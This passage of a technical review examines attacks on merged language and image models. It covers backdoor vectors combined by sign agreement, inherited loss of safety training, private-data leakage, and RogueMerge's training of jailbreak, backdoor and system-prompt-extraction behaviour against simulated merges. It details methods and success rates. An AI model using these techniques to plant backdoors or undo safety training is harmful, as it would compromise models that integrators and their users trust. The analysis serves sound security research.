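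The sparse vector is supposed to contain less irrelevant material that could interfere with other skills. Yuan and colleagues assume that it is orthogonal to the other suppliers' vectors, citing LoBAM and other work. Zhang, He and colleagues later measured a cosine of −0.01, which makes the assumption plausible, although they used different attack vectors. Yuan and colleagues report success rates above 90% on merged Llama-3-8B models, but later experiments with other settings did not reproduce this result.

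### Combining several attack vectors

Pawlak and colleagues treat the attack as a task vector. Their backdoor vector is the difference between a backdoored model and a clean model for the same task. LoBAM amplifies this same difference. Adding the vector to a clean model introduces the backdoor, and adding more of it makes the attack more successful with no visible loss of accuracy. Subtracting such a vector weakens the attack, and the researchers propose this subtraction as a defence.

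Pawlak's group concentrated on merges of ten models for the same task, one malicious and nine honest, each with a coefficient of 0.1. This setting should strongly dilute the malicious model's contribution. The group tested whether an attacker could do better by combining several backdoor vectors before supplying the model.

| What the attacker supplies | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| One BadMerging vector | 27.3% | 84.0% |
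| Average of several vectors | 27.6% | 84.8% |
| Combined vector, random entries kept | 35.9% | 92.6% |
| Combined vector, only entries whose signs agree | 97.2% | 99.99% |

Averaging the vectors barely helped the attack. Keeping only the weights that all the vectors change in the same direction helped much more. This step protects the backdoor during a merge, much as TIES uses a similar idea to protect skills. The researchers conclude that agreement in sign separates the attack from accidental differences between training runs.

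The size of the merged vector may explain part of the gain, though. The published procedure adds the vectors, while the averaging baseline divides their sum by the number of vectors. Entries with matching signs also add up to larger totals than entries with mixed signs, so the random selection does not fully rule out this explanation.

The method also helped a much simpler attack that uses a fixed patch as its trigger, an attack that merging should normally remove completely. Success rose from 0.2% to 12.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 0.3% to 29.5% on ImageNet100, with wide variation between runs. These rates are far below those for optimised triggers, so much of the resistance to dilution still seems to come from weaknesses in the base model.

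Backdoor vectors also resemble each other. Those from BadMerging had cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 between ordinary vectors for the same task. Adding one attack's vector made another attack more successful, especially when the two differed only in the trigger's position or the random numbers used to create it. The effect was weaker when the attacks had different target classes or tasks. The usual threat model assumes only one malicious supplier, so it may understate the danger when several suppliers plant similar backdoors.

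### Inherited loss of safety training

A merged model can inherit anything that fine-tuning changes, including a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that task arithmetic can remove safety as well as add it, since subtracting the task vector produced by safety training can undo that training. An integrator who adds a supplied vector that points against the direction of safety training gets the same effect. Pawlak and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this danger by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*.

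Merging benign models does not by itself remove safety training. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports tests of all ten pairwise merges of five specialist models built on safety-trained base models. Like the base models, the merged models almost never complied with plainly harmful requests. The paper also reports that merged models inherit weaknesses from their base model, so an attack prepared on the base model can work on them too.

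*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes a less favourable case, in which researchers blended instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. As the base model's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell towards the base model's scores, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

The merge formula may account for the different outcomes. Safety training already in the base model enters the merge at full strength, but the coefficient scales down safety training in a task vector, just as it scales down a backdoor. An integrator who relies on one safety-trained specialist to protect a merged model may therefore be using only three tenths of that training.

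*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* treats the base model as a "safety floor", on the grounds that mixing it with its instruction-tuned version cannot produce anything less safe than the base model. Even if that holds when neither model is malicious, a malicious supplier's vector can make the merged model less safe than the base model.

Zhang, He and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to measure how much unsafe behaviour a merged model inherits when the attacker does nothing to prepare for merging. The table lists jailbreaking success on out-of-domain prompts for each merging algorithm.

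| Merging algorithm | Clean merge | With the unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 18.3% | 41.7% |
| TIES | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| DELLA | 20.3% | 32.7% |
| AIM | 33.0% | 42.3% |

Under task arithmetic, the success rate more than doubled, but on in-domain prompts it averaged 3%, against 2% in the clean merge. The in-domain prompts are mostly simple harmful requests, while the out-of-domain ones include more elaborate attempts to get round a refusal. The merged model had inherited a weakness that simple requests did not reveal, so an integrator who tests only with such requests could conclude that merging had removed it.

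*AlignMerge* (2025) reports that after ordinary merging, a model's answers to some harmful and borderline prompts drifted away from those of the safety-trained model, though their toxicity scores stayed below the test's threshold for failure. A pass-or-fail measure can therefore miss a gradual loss of safety.

Some papers, including *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), report that merging models that each refuse harmful requests can produce a model that complies with them.

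### Leakage of private data

A malicious supplier can also try to make a merged model reveal private information that the supplier has never seen. Unlike in a backdoor attack, the attacker contributes only a tendency to reveal such information. The information itself comes from elsewhere, such as training data that another supplier's model has memorised or instructions that an operator adds later. If the two suppliers' task vectors barely interfere with each other, the merged model can inherit the memorised data from one and the tendency to reveal it from the other.

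Pawlak and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on attacks of this type. In *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, Guo, Shi and colleagues, who developed the PhiMM attack, describe the supplied model as a phishing model. *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, by Lu, Zuo and colleagues, is about stealing targeted personal information from safety-trained models.

System prompt extraction is a related threat. In tests by Zhang, He and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to reveal its system prompt passed on little of that behaviour unless the attacker had prepared it for merging. Without that preparation, in-domain success averaged 11% over the four algorithms, compared with 7.8% in the clean merge, a difference that could be due to chance. Out-of-domain success averaged 14.4%, compared with 8%. These figures exclude partial leaks, which could also expose confidential instructions.

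## The view that an attack must be trained against simulated merges

Most of the attacks described so far create a harmful behaviour first and then amplify it, hoping that enough of it will survive the merge. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that this cannot work reliably in a language model, where errors build up from one token to the next. In their attack, RogueMerge, the attacker simulates a merge at every training step and adjusts the task vector until the behaviour works in the simulated merged model.

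BadMerging already accounted for an unknown merging coefficient by blending the features of two image classifiers. RogueMerge instead applies the coefficient to the weights and adds interference from the other suppliers' models.

### The loss an attacker would like to minimise

The attack loss is low when a model gives the attacker's desired response to the attack prompts. Plain fine-tuning minimises this loss only for a coefficient of 1 and no other models. What the attacker really wants is a low average loss over all the merges that an integrator might perform:

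choose τ to minimise the average, over c and ε, of L(base weights + c × τ + ε)

Here τ is the attacker's task vector, c is its merging coefficient, ε is the benign update and L is the attack loss. Ideally the average would also cover attack prompts the attacker has never seen. RogueMerge handles these with a separate prompt-robustness term.

Because c is a single number, the attacker can easily average over it by drawing a new value at each training step from the range that integrators commonly use. The benign update is much harder to average over because it has one entry for every weight.

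### Why random interference teaches the attack so little

Llama-3-8B has about eight billion weights, and even LoRA, which the researchers used for fine-tuning, trains about 60 million parameters. That is too many dimensions to simulate a benign update in the obvious way, by repeatedly filling it with random numbers and measuring the attack loss.

In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any direction chosen in advance. For eight billion dimensions, that is about 1/90,000. If the attack is sensitive to one particular direction, random noise moves the weights in that direction by only about 1/90,000 of the noise's length. The attack loss hardly changes, so the attacker learns nothing about how to resist a harmful shift. Noise 90,000 times as long would move the weights far enough in that direction, but it would also wreck the rest of the model.

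Real task vectors also differ from random noise. The average cosines between attack vectors and benign vectors, −0.01 and 0.006, are small but dozens of times larger in magnitude than random directions would produce in 60 million dimensions. Zhang's group similarly argues that random samples miss the structure of the interference that a real merge causes.

### Bounding the interference and taking its worst case

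RogueMerge avoids this problem with two approximations. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that most of a benign update has no bearing on the attack, because it is nearly orthogonal to the directions on which the attack depends. They keep only the part that does affect the attack, and assume that its length is no more than a small radius, δ. They then replace the average over this interference with its worst case:

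choose τ to minimise the average, over c, of [the highest value of L(base weights + c × τ + e) for any e with ‖e‖ ≤ δ]

Here ‖e‖ is the length of the disturbance e. This is min-max optimisation, which chooses the weights that do best under the worst disturbance within a stated limit. The attacker does not need to know in advance which directions affect the attack, because the search for the highest loss finds them.

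If the attack loss is low at the worst point within the radius, it is low everywhere within the radius and therefore low on average. The attack should then survive whichever benign models the integrator picks, as long as their effective interference is no larger than δ.

Nothing guarantees that the change from a real merge will stay within δ. The attacker chooses δ without measuring the other suppliers' vectors. The small cosines with the attack vector are weak evidence that a small bound is enough, because they do not measure how large the change would be. In the earlier network with two weights, a benign update at right angles to the attack can still halve its effect. The worst-case search would consider such a change, but only up to δ.

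Zhang, He and colleagues reply that the exact bound, δ, matters little. Jailbreaking success rose with δ at first and then levelled off. They also expect an attack trained against the worst small disturbance to tolerate larger ones, as happens in adversarial training, where a developer trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail. The levelling off suggests that an attacker need not choose δ precisely, but it doesn't show that real interference stays within the chosen bound. Backdoors and system prompt extraction also needed a bound four times as large as the other two attacks did. The researchers think the attacks that needed the larger bound depend on a few precise activations, which interference can easily disturb.

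### A merge with one weight

An invented model with a single weight, w, shows what this training does. The base value of w is 0, and the attack loss is (w − 1)², so the attack works best at w = 1. The attacker supplies a change a, which the integrator multiplies by a coefficient c that is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.4. The other models add a shift e between −0.1 and 0.1, so the merged weight is w = c × a + e.

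The worst disturbance always pushes w further from 1, which makes the worst-case loss (|c × a − 1| + 0.1)².

| Attacker's change a | Worst-case loss at c = 0.25 | Worst-case loss at c = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain fine-tuning) | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 (exact at c = 0.4) | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 2.85 (best on average) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 4 (exact at c = 0.25) | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

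A change of 1 would be perfect without a merge, but it leaves w far too low after merging. The best compromise, 2.85, falls somewhat short at the lower coefficient and overshoots at the higher one. Simply amplifying the attack by 2.5, much as LoBAM does, would work almost as well here.

The disturbance hardly matters in this example, since the best change is 2.85 with it and would be 2.92 without it. With only one weight, the attacker can choose how far to move but can't find a setting that tolerates the disturbance better, because the loss curve has the same shape throughout. A real network has many weight settings that produce much the same behaviour, and some tolerate interference far better than others.

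### Why flat minima survive a merge

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which any small move raises the loss. Near a minimum, a disturbance raises the loss by about half the curvature times the square of the disturbance's length. A disturbance of 0.2 therefore raises the loss by 2.0 if the curvature is 100, but by 0.02 if the curvature is 1. Two attacks could work equally well before the disturbance, yet only the one in the flatter minimum would still work after it.

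Training against random noise can also miss directions in which the attack loss curves sharply. Suppose a model has a million weights, and the attack loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and is flat along all the others. A disturbance of 0.2 along that direction raises the loss by 2.0. A random disturbance of the same length raises it by only 0.000002 on average, so training against random noise would do almost nothing to move the attack out of this sharp minimum.

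Researchers looked for flat minima long before anyone applied the idea to merging attacks. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) trained benign models to have a low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of their weights, so that they would make fewer mistakes on new data. Their method minimises the highest loss within a radius, as RogueMerge does, but has no merging coefficient. In one test with a standard image classifier, it reduced the error rate on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%.

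*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) applied worst-case weight changes to classifiers that also had to withstand manipulated images. The method limits the change in each layer to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights, partly because distances between weights can be misleading. In a common type of network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's behaviour the same, but alters how sharply the loss appears to rise when the weights change by a fixed amount.

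Of the training methods compared in the same paper, the one with the flattest loss did not produce the most robust classifier, because it stopped before the classifier had learned its task well enough. Similarly, a flat region helps an attacker only if the attack works there.

The link to merging comes from Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, who wanted the skills of honest models to survive. From one supplier's point of view, merging changes the finished model's weights by:

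(c − 1) × the supplier's task vector + the other models' contribution

The first term is the shrinkage that the merging coefficient causes. Lee and colleagues treat the whole sum as an unknown disturbance and look for a flat minimum around the finished model. RogueMerge instead simulates the shrinkage directly, by multiplying the task vector by a coefficient, and uses the worst-case search only for the other models' contribution. This makes sense because the shrinkage is large and its direction is known. A small neighbourhood around the unmerged model might not contain the merged one.

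### Estimating the worst disturbance in one step

An exact search for the worst disturbance would be far too slow to repeat at every training step. Zhang, He and colleagues instead estimate it from the gradient, a list that gives the slope of the attack loss with respect to each weight. They calculate the gradient g at the simulated merged model, before adding any interference, and take one step of length δ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

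estimated worst disturbance = δ × g / ‖g‖

For example, if three weights have slopes of 3, 4 and 0, the gradient has a length of 5. With δ = 0.1, the disturbance is (0.06, 0.08, 0), and the increase in loss estimated from the slopes is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The attacker then adjusts the task vector to lower the loss at the disturbed weights. Foret and colleagues use the same one-step estimate.

The estimate treats the loss as a straight slope, which is reasonable only over short distances. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on adapting language models while they are in use, gives a general bound on the error. If the gradient changes by no more than β per unit of distance, the true worst-case rise in the loss differs from δ‖g‖ by at most:

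βδ² / 2

In the one-weight example, β is 2 and δ is 0.1, so the error is at most 0.01. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, the true rise is 0.16 and the estimate is 0.15, so the error equals this limit.

The bound grows with the square of δ, so a radius four times as large makes it sixteen times as loose. The guarantee is therefore weakest for backdoors and system prompt extraction, which need the larger radius. Zhang's group gives no value of β for its models, so the size of the error is unknown. The group's error bound applies only to the prompt-robustness term.

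Curvature can also make the one-step estimate miss the direction that raises the attack loss most. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that the step is optimal when the loss is linear, but generally not when it curves. Suppose the attack loss has a slope of 1 and no curvature along one weight, and a slope of 0 and a curvature of 100 along another. With a radius of 0.2, the one-step estimate moves along the first weight and raises the loss by 0.2, while moving the same distance along the second would raise it by 2.0.

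This weakness is most serious near a minimum, where the slopes shrink towards zero and the curvature determines how much damage a disturbance does. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) similarly notes that the slope often dominates the estimate. A method meant to find flat minima may therefore be poor at detecting when the minimum it has reached is sharp.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around an image classifier during this kind of training. The method calculates a gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones. Ideally, that gradient would point from the original weights towards the worst nearby point, so that the update moves directly away from it. Chen and Zhou found that the gradient's direction was often inaccurate and that its accuracy varied during training, though it was still more accurate than the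 ordinary gradient's. Taking more steps did not reliably help, and in their simulation on a two-dimensional loss it made the direction worse.

A more exact calculation is not always better. Foret and colleagues left some terms out of their gradient to save time, and restoring them in an early experiment made the results worse. The approximation may therefore be good enough for RogueMerge, but the attack does not have the guarantee that the min-max formula seems to offer. If the one-step search misses the worst disturbance, the attack could still fail within the radius despite a low training loss.

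### Keeping the model useful

RogueMerge adds two terms to the attack loss to keep both the supplied model and the merged one acceptable to an integrator. The first is the supplied model's ordinary training loss on its advertised task before merging. The second, the utility loss, measures how well the simulated merged model answers ordinary prompts. The attacker has no data from the other suppliers, so these prompts also come from the advertised task.

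Before merging, the malicious models had utility ratios of 221% to 234% on instruction following, close to the honest model's 226%. The next table shows the ratios after merging by task arithmetic.

| Task | Clean merge | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 146% | 179% | 183% | 160% | 173% |
| Mathematics | 113% | 115% | 115% | 111% | 111% |
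| Multilingual questions | 106% | 104% | 104% | 102% | 105% |
| Medical questions | 126% | 132% | 132% | 139% | 127% |
| Average | 123% | 132% | 133% | 128% | 129% |

Every malicious merge had a higher average score than the clean one. Zhang, He and colleagues suggest that training under simulated interference makes the malicious task vector more compatible with merging in general. The scores on individual tasks support a narrower explanation, because most of the gain was in instruction following, the malicious model's own task, while mathematics hardly changed and multilingual performance fell slightly. The attacker had trained the model to follow instructions at realistic merging coefficients, whereas the honest supplier had trained only at full strength. Lee and colleagues sought much the same benefit for honest suppliers, so better performance after merging is not alone a sign of an attack.

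The utility term provides no worst-case protection, although Zhang's group also claims that it keeps the model functional under worst-case interference. The attacker calculates the disturbance from the attack loss and reuses it for the utility loss, but the worst disturbance for an attack is not generally the worst for answering medical questions. If the gradients of the two losses had a cosine of 0.01, the reused disturbance would raise the utility loss by only about 1% as much as the worst one of the same length. If the cosine were negative, the reused disturbance would improve ordinary performance. The measured scores do show that the merged models remained useful in the merges tested.

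### How much the simulation adds

The researchers ran an ablation, adding the parts of the attack one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives the attack success rates without the prompt-robustness term.

| Merging algorithm and training | Jailbreaking, in-domain | Jailbreaking, out-of-domain | System prompt extraction, in-domain | System prompt extraction, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
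| Task arithmetic, clean merge | 3% | 18.3% | 9% | 6% |
| Task arithmetic, plain fine-tuning | 4% | 41.7% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Task arithmetic, simulated merges | 42% | 61% | 63% | 71.5% |
| TIES, clean merge | 2% | 36.3% | 7% | 9.5% |
| TIES, plain fine-tuning | 3% | 43% | 13% | 15% |
| TIES, simulated merges | 57% | 64.7% | 69% | 80.5% |

Under task arithmetic, simulation raised in-domain jailbreaking from 4% to 42% and in-domain system prompt extraction from 10% to 63%. Both differences are well beyond the sampling error for 100 prompts. The attack did at least as well under TIES, although the attacker had simulated only the basic merge formula.

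Simulating merges during training helped least with out-of-domain jailbreaking, where plain fine-tuning had already weakened the model's refusals. Simulation added about 19 percentage points there under task arithmetic and 22 under TIES. It helped most where attacks trained by plain fine-tuning had almost no effect after the merge.

The ablation covers only two of the four threats and leaves out backdoors, which plain fine-tuning failed to preserve at all. It therefore does not show how much of RogueMerge's success with backdoors comes from simulation. The rows for simulated merges also combine three changes: a random coefficient, the worst-case disturbance and the utility term.

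When Zhang's group replaced the worst-case disturbance with random noise, system prompt extraction succeeded less than 30% of the time, whether or not they limited the size of the noise. The random-noise versions presumably still used a random coefficient. If so, most of the gain came from the worst-case search, unlike in the one-weight example, where the coefficient accounted for nearly all of the gain.

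Random noise is a weak alternative, though, because the geometry of high-dimensional spaces is enough reason to expect it to fail. Real benign task vectors would have been a harder comparison. Training with them barely improved BadMerging on image classifiers, but the ablation does not include an equivalent result for language models.

Zhang, He and colleagues tested two more serious alternatives to their simulation: the method of Lee, Jung and Baik, and adversarial weight perturbation. They report that jailbreaking success over all the prompts fell by 38.3% and 30.3% respectively, from 69.8% with the full attack. If these reductions are percentage points, the alternatives succeeded 31.5% and 39.5% of the time, and the first did no better than plain fine-tuning without simulation, which succeeded 32.3% of the time on the same prompts. If the reductions are relative, the two rates were about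 43% and 49%, still well below the full attack's.

The researchers give two reasons for the difference. First, both alternatives protect the supplied model at full strength, not a simulated merge in which the coefficient has already reduced its task vector. Second, both base the size of the disturbance on the size of the malicious model's weights, although interference from other suppliers does not depend on those weights. The comparison does not show which reason matters more.

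Zhang's group believes that RogueMerge works because it moves the attack into a flat region of the loss. The evidence is indirect. The attack survives merging and keeps working under a range of settings, but the group does not report the curvature of the attack loss or how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from the simulated merge. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, by contrast, plots the loss at increasing distances from the trained weights.

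Amplification is another possible explanation. In the one-weight example, the attack survived because the attacker's change grew from 1 to 2.85, while the curvature stayed the same. Training with small coefficients could also enlarge the malicious part of a real task vector. If the versions with random noise also used random coefficients, their poor results suggest that amplification is not the whole explanation. A direct test would compare attack vectors of equal length, trained with and without the worst-case search, and measure how quickly the attack loss rises around each merged model.

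## How the attack is made to work on prompts it was not trained on

Simulated merges prepare the attack for unknown weights, but the attacker also cannot predict the prompts. In the jailbreaking experiments, Zhang, He and colleagues train the attack on short, direct harmful requests from a single public dataset. The merged model must then comply with prompts that other people wrote, including elaborate ones that users have shared online.

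For backdoors and prompt injection, the unfamiliar prompts come from other suppliers' tasks. The attacker trains on instruction-following examples, and the trigger or injected instruction is then tested in a prompt such as a mathematics problem. For system prompt extraction, the test uses system prompts from other sources, some with explicit defences, and extraction requests in wording that the attacker never trained on.

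A low loss on the attack set doesn't guarantee success on other prompts. A model can overfit, meaning that it fits the exact wording of its training examples but fails on a paraphrase. To reduce overfitting, Zhang's group adds a prompt-robustness term to the attack loss. The term comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case over all data distributions close to the training data.

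### Distributions close to the training data

RogueMerge uses distributionally robust optimisation to keep an attack working when prompts differ from those used in training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on one data distribution, the training set. A distribution specifies which inputs occur and how often. Distributionally robust optimisation considers every distribution close to the training set and minimises the highest average loss among them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) used this approach to defend models against manipulated inputs in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

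The method uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how close two distributions are. This distance treats each distribution as a pile of sand and measures how far, on average, the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Suppose a training set has two examples, at positions 0 and 1 on a line. Moving the second example to 1.2 shifts half of the sand by 0.2, so the distance between the old and new sets is 0.1. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains all the distributions within a distance ρ of the training set.

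Sinha and colleagues explain why the Wasserstein distance suits unseen data. Several common alternatives work well only for a fixed set of possible inputs, so they allow changes in how often existing examples appear but don't allow new ones. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with inputs missing from the training set.

Zhang, He and colleagues use the strictest version of the distance, which limits how far any single example may move rather than how far examples move on average. Moving one example from 1 to 1.2 then counts as a distance of 0.2, however many other examples stay where they are. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show that in the worst case under this version, each training example moves separately to the point within ρ where its loss is highest. The ball therefore covers a new prompt only if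 that prompt lies within ρ of one the attacker already has.

### Replacing the worst case with a slope

Let z stand for an attack prompt together with the response the attacker wants, and ℓ(z) for the attack loss on that pair. RogueMerge calculates this loss on the simulated merged model, after adding the worst-case disturbance to its weights. Ideally, the attacker would minimise:

the highest average of ℓ(z) over any distribution Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ

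Here P is the attack set and W is the Wasserstein distance. Searching every such distribution is far too slow, so RogueMerge minimises this instead:

average of ℓ(z) + ρ × average sensitivity of ℓ to its input

The sensitivity is the slope of the loss as the prompt moves in the steepest direction. If the loss keeps rising at that slope, moving a prompt by ρ adds at most ρ times the slope to its loss, and averaging over all the prompts gives the formula. The merge simulation also uses slopes, but those measure how the loss changes with the weights, which stay fixed here.

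For example, if two prompts have slopes of 1 and 3, their average sensitivity is 2, and a radius of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the loss. A less strict Wasserstein distance would limit only the average distance moved, so the worst case could leave the first prompt alone and move the second twice as far, which would add 0.3. For a given radius, RogueMerge's version therefore puts less pressure on the prompts where the attack is most fragile. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) links the average-distance version to a penalty on how steep the loss can be anywhere.

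To lower the sensitivity, training has to work out how it changes with the weights. The sensitivity is already the size of a gradient, so this means taking the gradient of a gradient, which Zhang, He and colleagues consider too expensive for a model with billions of weights. They estimate it from two values of the loss:

estimated sensitivity = |ℓ(z + νd) − ℓ(z)| / ν

Here d is the unit vector in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ν is a small step. This finite-difference estimate measures how much the loss rises over that step and assumes that it keeps rising at the same rate.

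### Moving embeddings and fixing the response

The calculation requires an input that can change by a tiny amount, as the brightness of a pixel can. Words can't, because there is nothing halfway between "recipe" and "plan". But a language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, so Zhang, He and colleagues shift the embeddings instead of changing the words.

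They also forbid changes to the desired response by giving such changes an infinite cost in the Wasserstein distance. Otherwise the worst distribution could pair a prompt with the wrong response, and the attacker would train the model to produce it. Sinha and colleagues had already used an infinite cost to keep an example's label fixed while its input changed. Gao and colleagues note that this assumption fits tasks whose training labels are correct.

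A fixed response suits backdoors, because the attacker wants the same text after every prompt that contains the trigger. It suits system prompt extraction less well, because the correct response is a copy of the system prompt and so changes with it. The ball around a known system prompt's embeddings therefore can't contain a new system prompt paired with its correct response. The loss term can train the model to tolerate small shifts in those embeddings, but the model has to generalize from that training for any success on new system prompts.

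### How accurate the approximation is

A loss of z² illustrates the size of the errors. Here z is a single number, equal to 1, and the radius is 0.1. The slope of z² is 2z, which is 2 at z = 1.

| Calculation | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Exact: 1.1² | 1.21 |
| First-order: 1 + 0.1 × 2 | 1.20 |
| Finite-difference, with a step of 0.01: 1 + 0.1 × 2.01 | 1.201 |

The first-order value is too low because the curve gets steeper between 1 and 1.1. The finite-difference value uses the rise from 1² to 1.01², which is 0.0201. Dividing by 0.01 gives a slope of 2.01, slightly steeper than the true slope at z = 1.

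Zhang, He and colleagues prove a general bound on the error, provided that the loss is smooth. Their condition, Hölder continuity, limits how quickly the slope can change. For two inputs a distance r apart, the gradients may differ by at most C × r^k, where C is a constant and k is between 0 and 1. The error of the approximation is then of the order of:

ρ^(1+k) + ρν^k

The first part of the error comes from treating the loss as linear. When a prompt moves a distance ρ, the slope of the loss can change by up to C × ρ^k, and adding up these changes gives an error of at most C × ρ^(1+k) / (1 + k). The second part comes from estimating the slope with a finite step ν, and is at most C × ρν^k / (1 + k).

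In the example, the slope changes by 2 for each unit of z, so C is 2 and k is 1. The two limits are 0.01 and 0.001, and the errors in the table are exactly that large. The errors have opposite signs, so the finite-difference value is only 0.009 below the exact one.

The approximation can completely miss a nearby increase in the loss when the loss is not smooth. Suppose the loss is 0 for any z below 0 and equals z above it. At z = −0.05, the slope is 0, and a step of 0.01 doesn't reach the point where the loss starts to rise. Both approximations give a worst case of 0, but moving by 0.1 would raise the loss to 0.05. An attack that works on the training wording but fails abruptly on slightly different wording would behave this way. Sinha and colleagues note that finding the worst nearby input is computationally intractable in general for networks built from ReLU units, whose outputs have this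 kind of kink.

Zhang's group gives no values of C or k, so the size of the error in the experiments is unknown, as it is for the merge simulation. The bound does show that the approximation improves as the radius shrinks. But a smaller ball covers fewer prompts, and even a perfect approximation inside it would give no information about prompts outside it.

### The precedent from image classification

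RogueMerge's method builds on *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* (2020), in which Kwon, Kim and colleagues proved that the average loss plus a gradient penalty approximates the worst-case loss, with an error of order ρ^(1+k). Gao and colleagues had published a similar result in 2017. Their theorem also covers the strict version of the distance that RogueMerge uses, which Kwon and colleagues' theorem does not. RogueMerge adds the finite-difference estimate, the second part of the error bound and the changes needed for text.

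Zhang, He and colleagues call the earlier method the Wasserstein Robust Model, or WRM. Sinha and colleagues had already used the same abbreviation for a different procedure, which searches for harmful inputs in several steps and penalises the distance moved.

Kwon and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers by turning a small share of the pixels black or white. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the classifiers were on these CIFAR-100 images than on clean ones.

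| Noisy pixels | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with robust training | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.5 | 11.4 | 49% |
| 2% | 42.8 | 26.5 | 38% |
| 4% | 61.7 | 50.0 | 19% |

Robust training prevented about half of the damage from light noise but less than a fifth of the damage from the heaviest. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.4% to 73.5%. The robustly trained networks had smaller gradients on test images, which is what the penalty should produce.

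Sinha and colleagues found a similar limit with their procedure. It matched or beat the alternatives against changes too small to notice, but did worse against large ones. These results suggest that RogueMerge's term helps most with prompts that closely resemble the attack set.

### What the term adds to the attack

Zhang, He and colleagues tested the term by adding it to an attack that already used simulated merges. The table gives attack success rates after merging.

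| Threat and prompts | Merging algorithm | Without the term | With the term | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking, in-domain | Task arithmetic | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| Jailbreaking, in-domain | TIES | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Jailbreaking, out-of-domain | Task arithmetic | 61% | 67.7% | 6.7 |
| Jailbreaking, out-of-domain | TIES | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 |
| System prompt extraction, in-domain | Task arithmetic | 63% | 78% | 15 |
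| System prompt extraction, in-domain | TIES | 69% | 80% | 11 |
| System prompt extraction, out-of-domain | Task arithmetic | 71.5% | 78% | 6.5 |
| System prompt extraction, out-of-domain | TIES | 80.5% | 83.5% | 3 |

The gain on in-domain jailbreaking is far too large to be chance. The out-of-domain gains are much smaller, and with 300 jailbreaking prompts and 200 extraction prompts, chance could account for any one of them. All four are positive, which makes a small real effect more likely, but the tests share prompts and malicious models, so the four results aren't independent.

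The prompt-robustness term accounts for only a small part of the attack's success on unfamiliar (out-of-domain) jailbreaking prompts. Under task arithmetic, the full attack raised success on these prompts by 49 points over the clean merge, and the term contributed about 7 of those points. On in-domain prompts, it contributed 34 of the 73 points gained. Plain fine-tuning and simulated merges account for the rest in both cases.

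The extra robustness did not make the merged models less useful. In all four comparisons, their average utility ratio stayed the same or rose by at most four percentage points.

In a separate test, Zhang's group rewrote the in-domain jailbreaking requests as role-based prompts and as questions. The term raised success by 34 points on the original requests, 27 on the questions and 20 on the role-based prompts. The group attributes the smaller gains to the rewritten prompts being further from the training data. That is plausible, but the group does not report the distances or the starting success rates. If the attack without the term already worked better on role-based prompts, there was less room for improvement.

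The rewritten prompts ask for the same kinds of harmful content as the originals, so the test is better evidence that the attack works on new phrasing than that it works on new kinds of request. The gain was only about 7 points on the out-of-domain datasets, which are a harder test.

Zhang, He and colleagues also found that a larger radius consistently improved success on unseen prompts but slightly reduced usefulness. The radius affected jailbreaking more than backdoors, which they attribute to the greater variety of jailbreaking prompts. A backdoor has the same trigger in every prompt, so it has less to generalise. Jailbreaking success also rose when the attacker had more example requests to train on, so the term did not fully make up for a small attack set.

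### Nearby embeddings and distant prompts

The gains are uneven because of the ball's shape. Zhang, He and colleagues say that it captures local variation and so covers more of the unseen in-domain prompts than of the out-of-domain ones. They keep the radius small because a larger one would make the approximation less accurate and admit embeddings that match no real text, which could reduce the model's usefulness.

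Most points in the ball around a prompt's embeddings do not correspond to any sequence of words, so no user could type them. Replacing a single word moves its embedding by a fixed amount, which may be larger than the ball's radius. A paraphrase with more words is even further away because it has more embeddings than the original, and the distance between the two is undefined unless the shorter prompt is padded. A long role-play scenario is therefore unlikely to fall inside the ball around a ten-word request at any practical radius.

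The term can still help with prompts outside the ball. Making the loss less sensitive to small changes may encourage the model to respond to what the training prompts have in common instead of their exact wording. The 20-point gain on role-based prompts is some evidence for this, but the error bound does not guarantee it.

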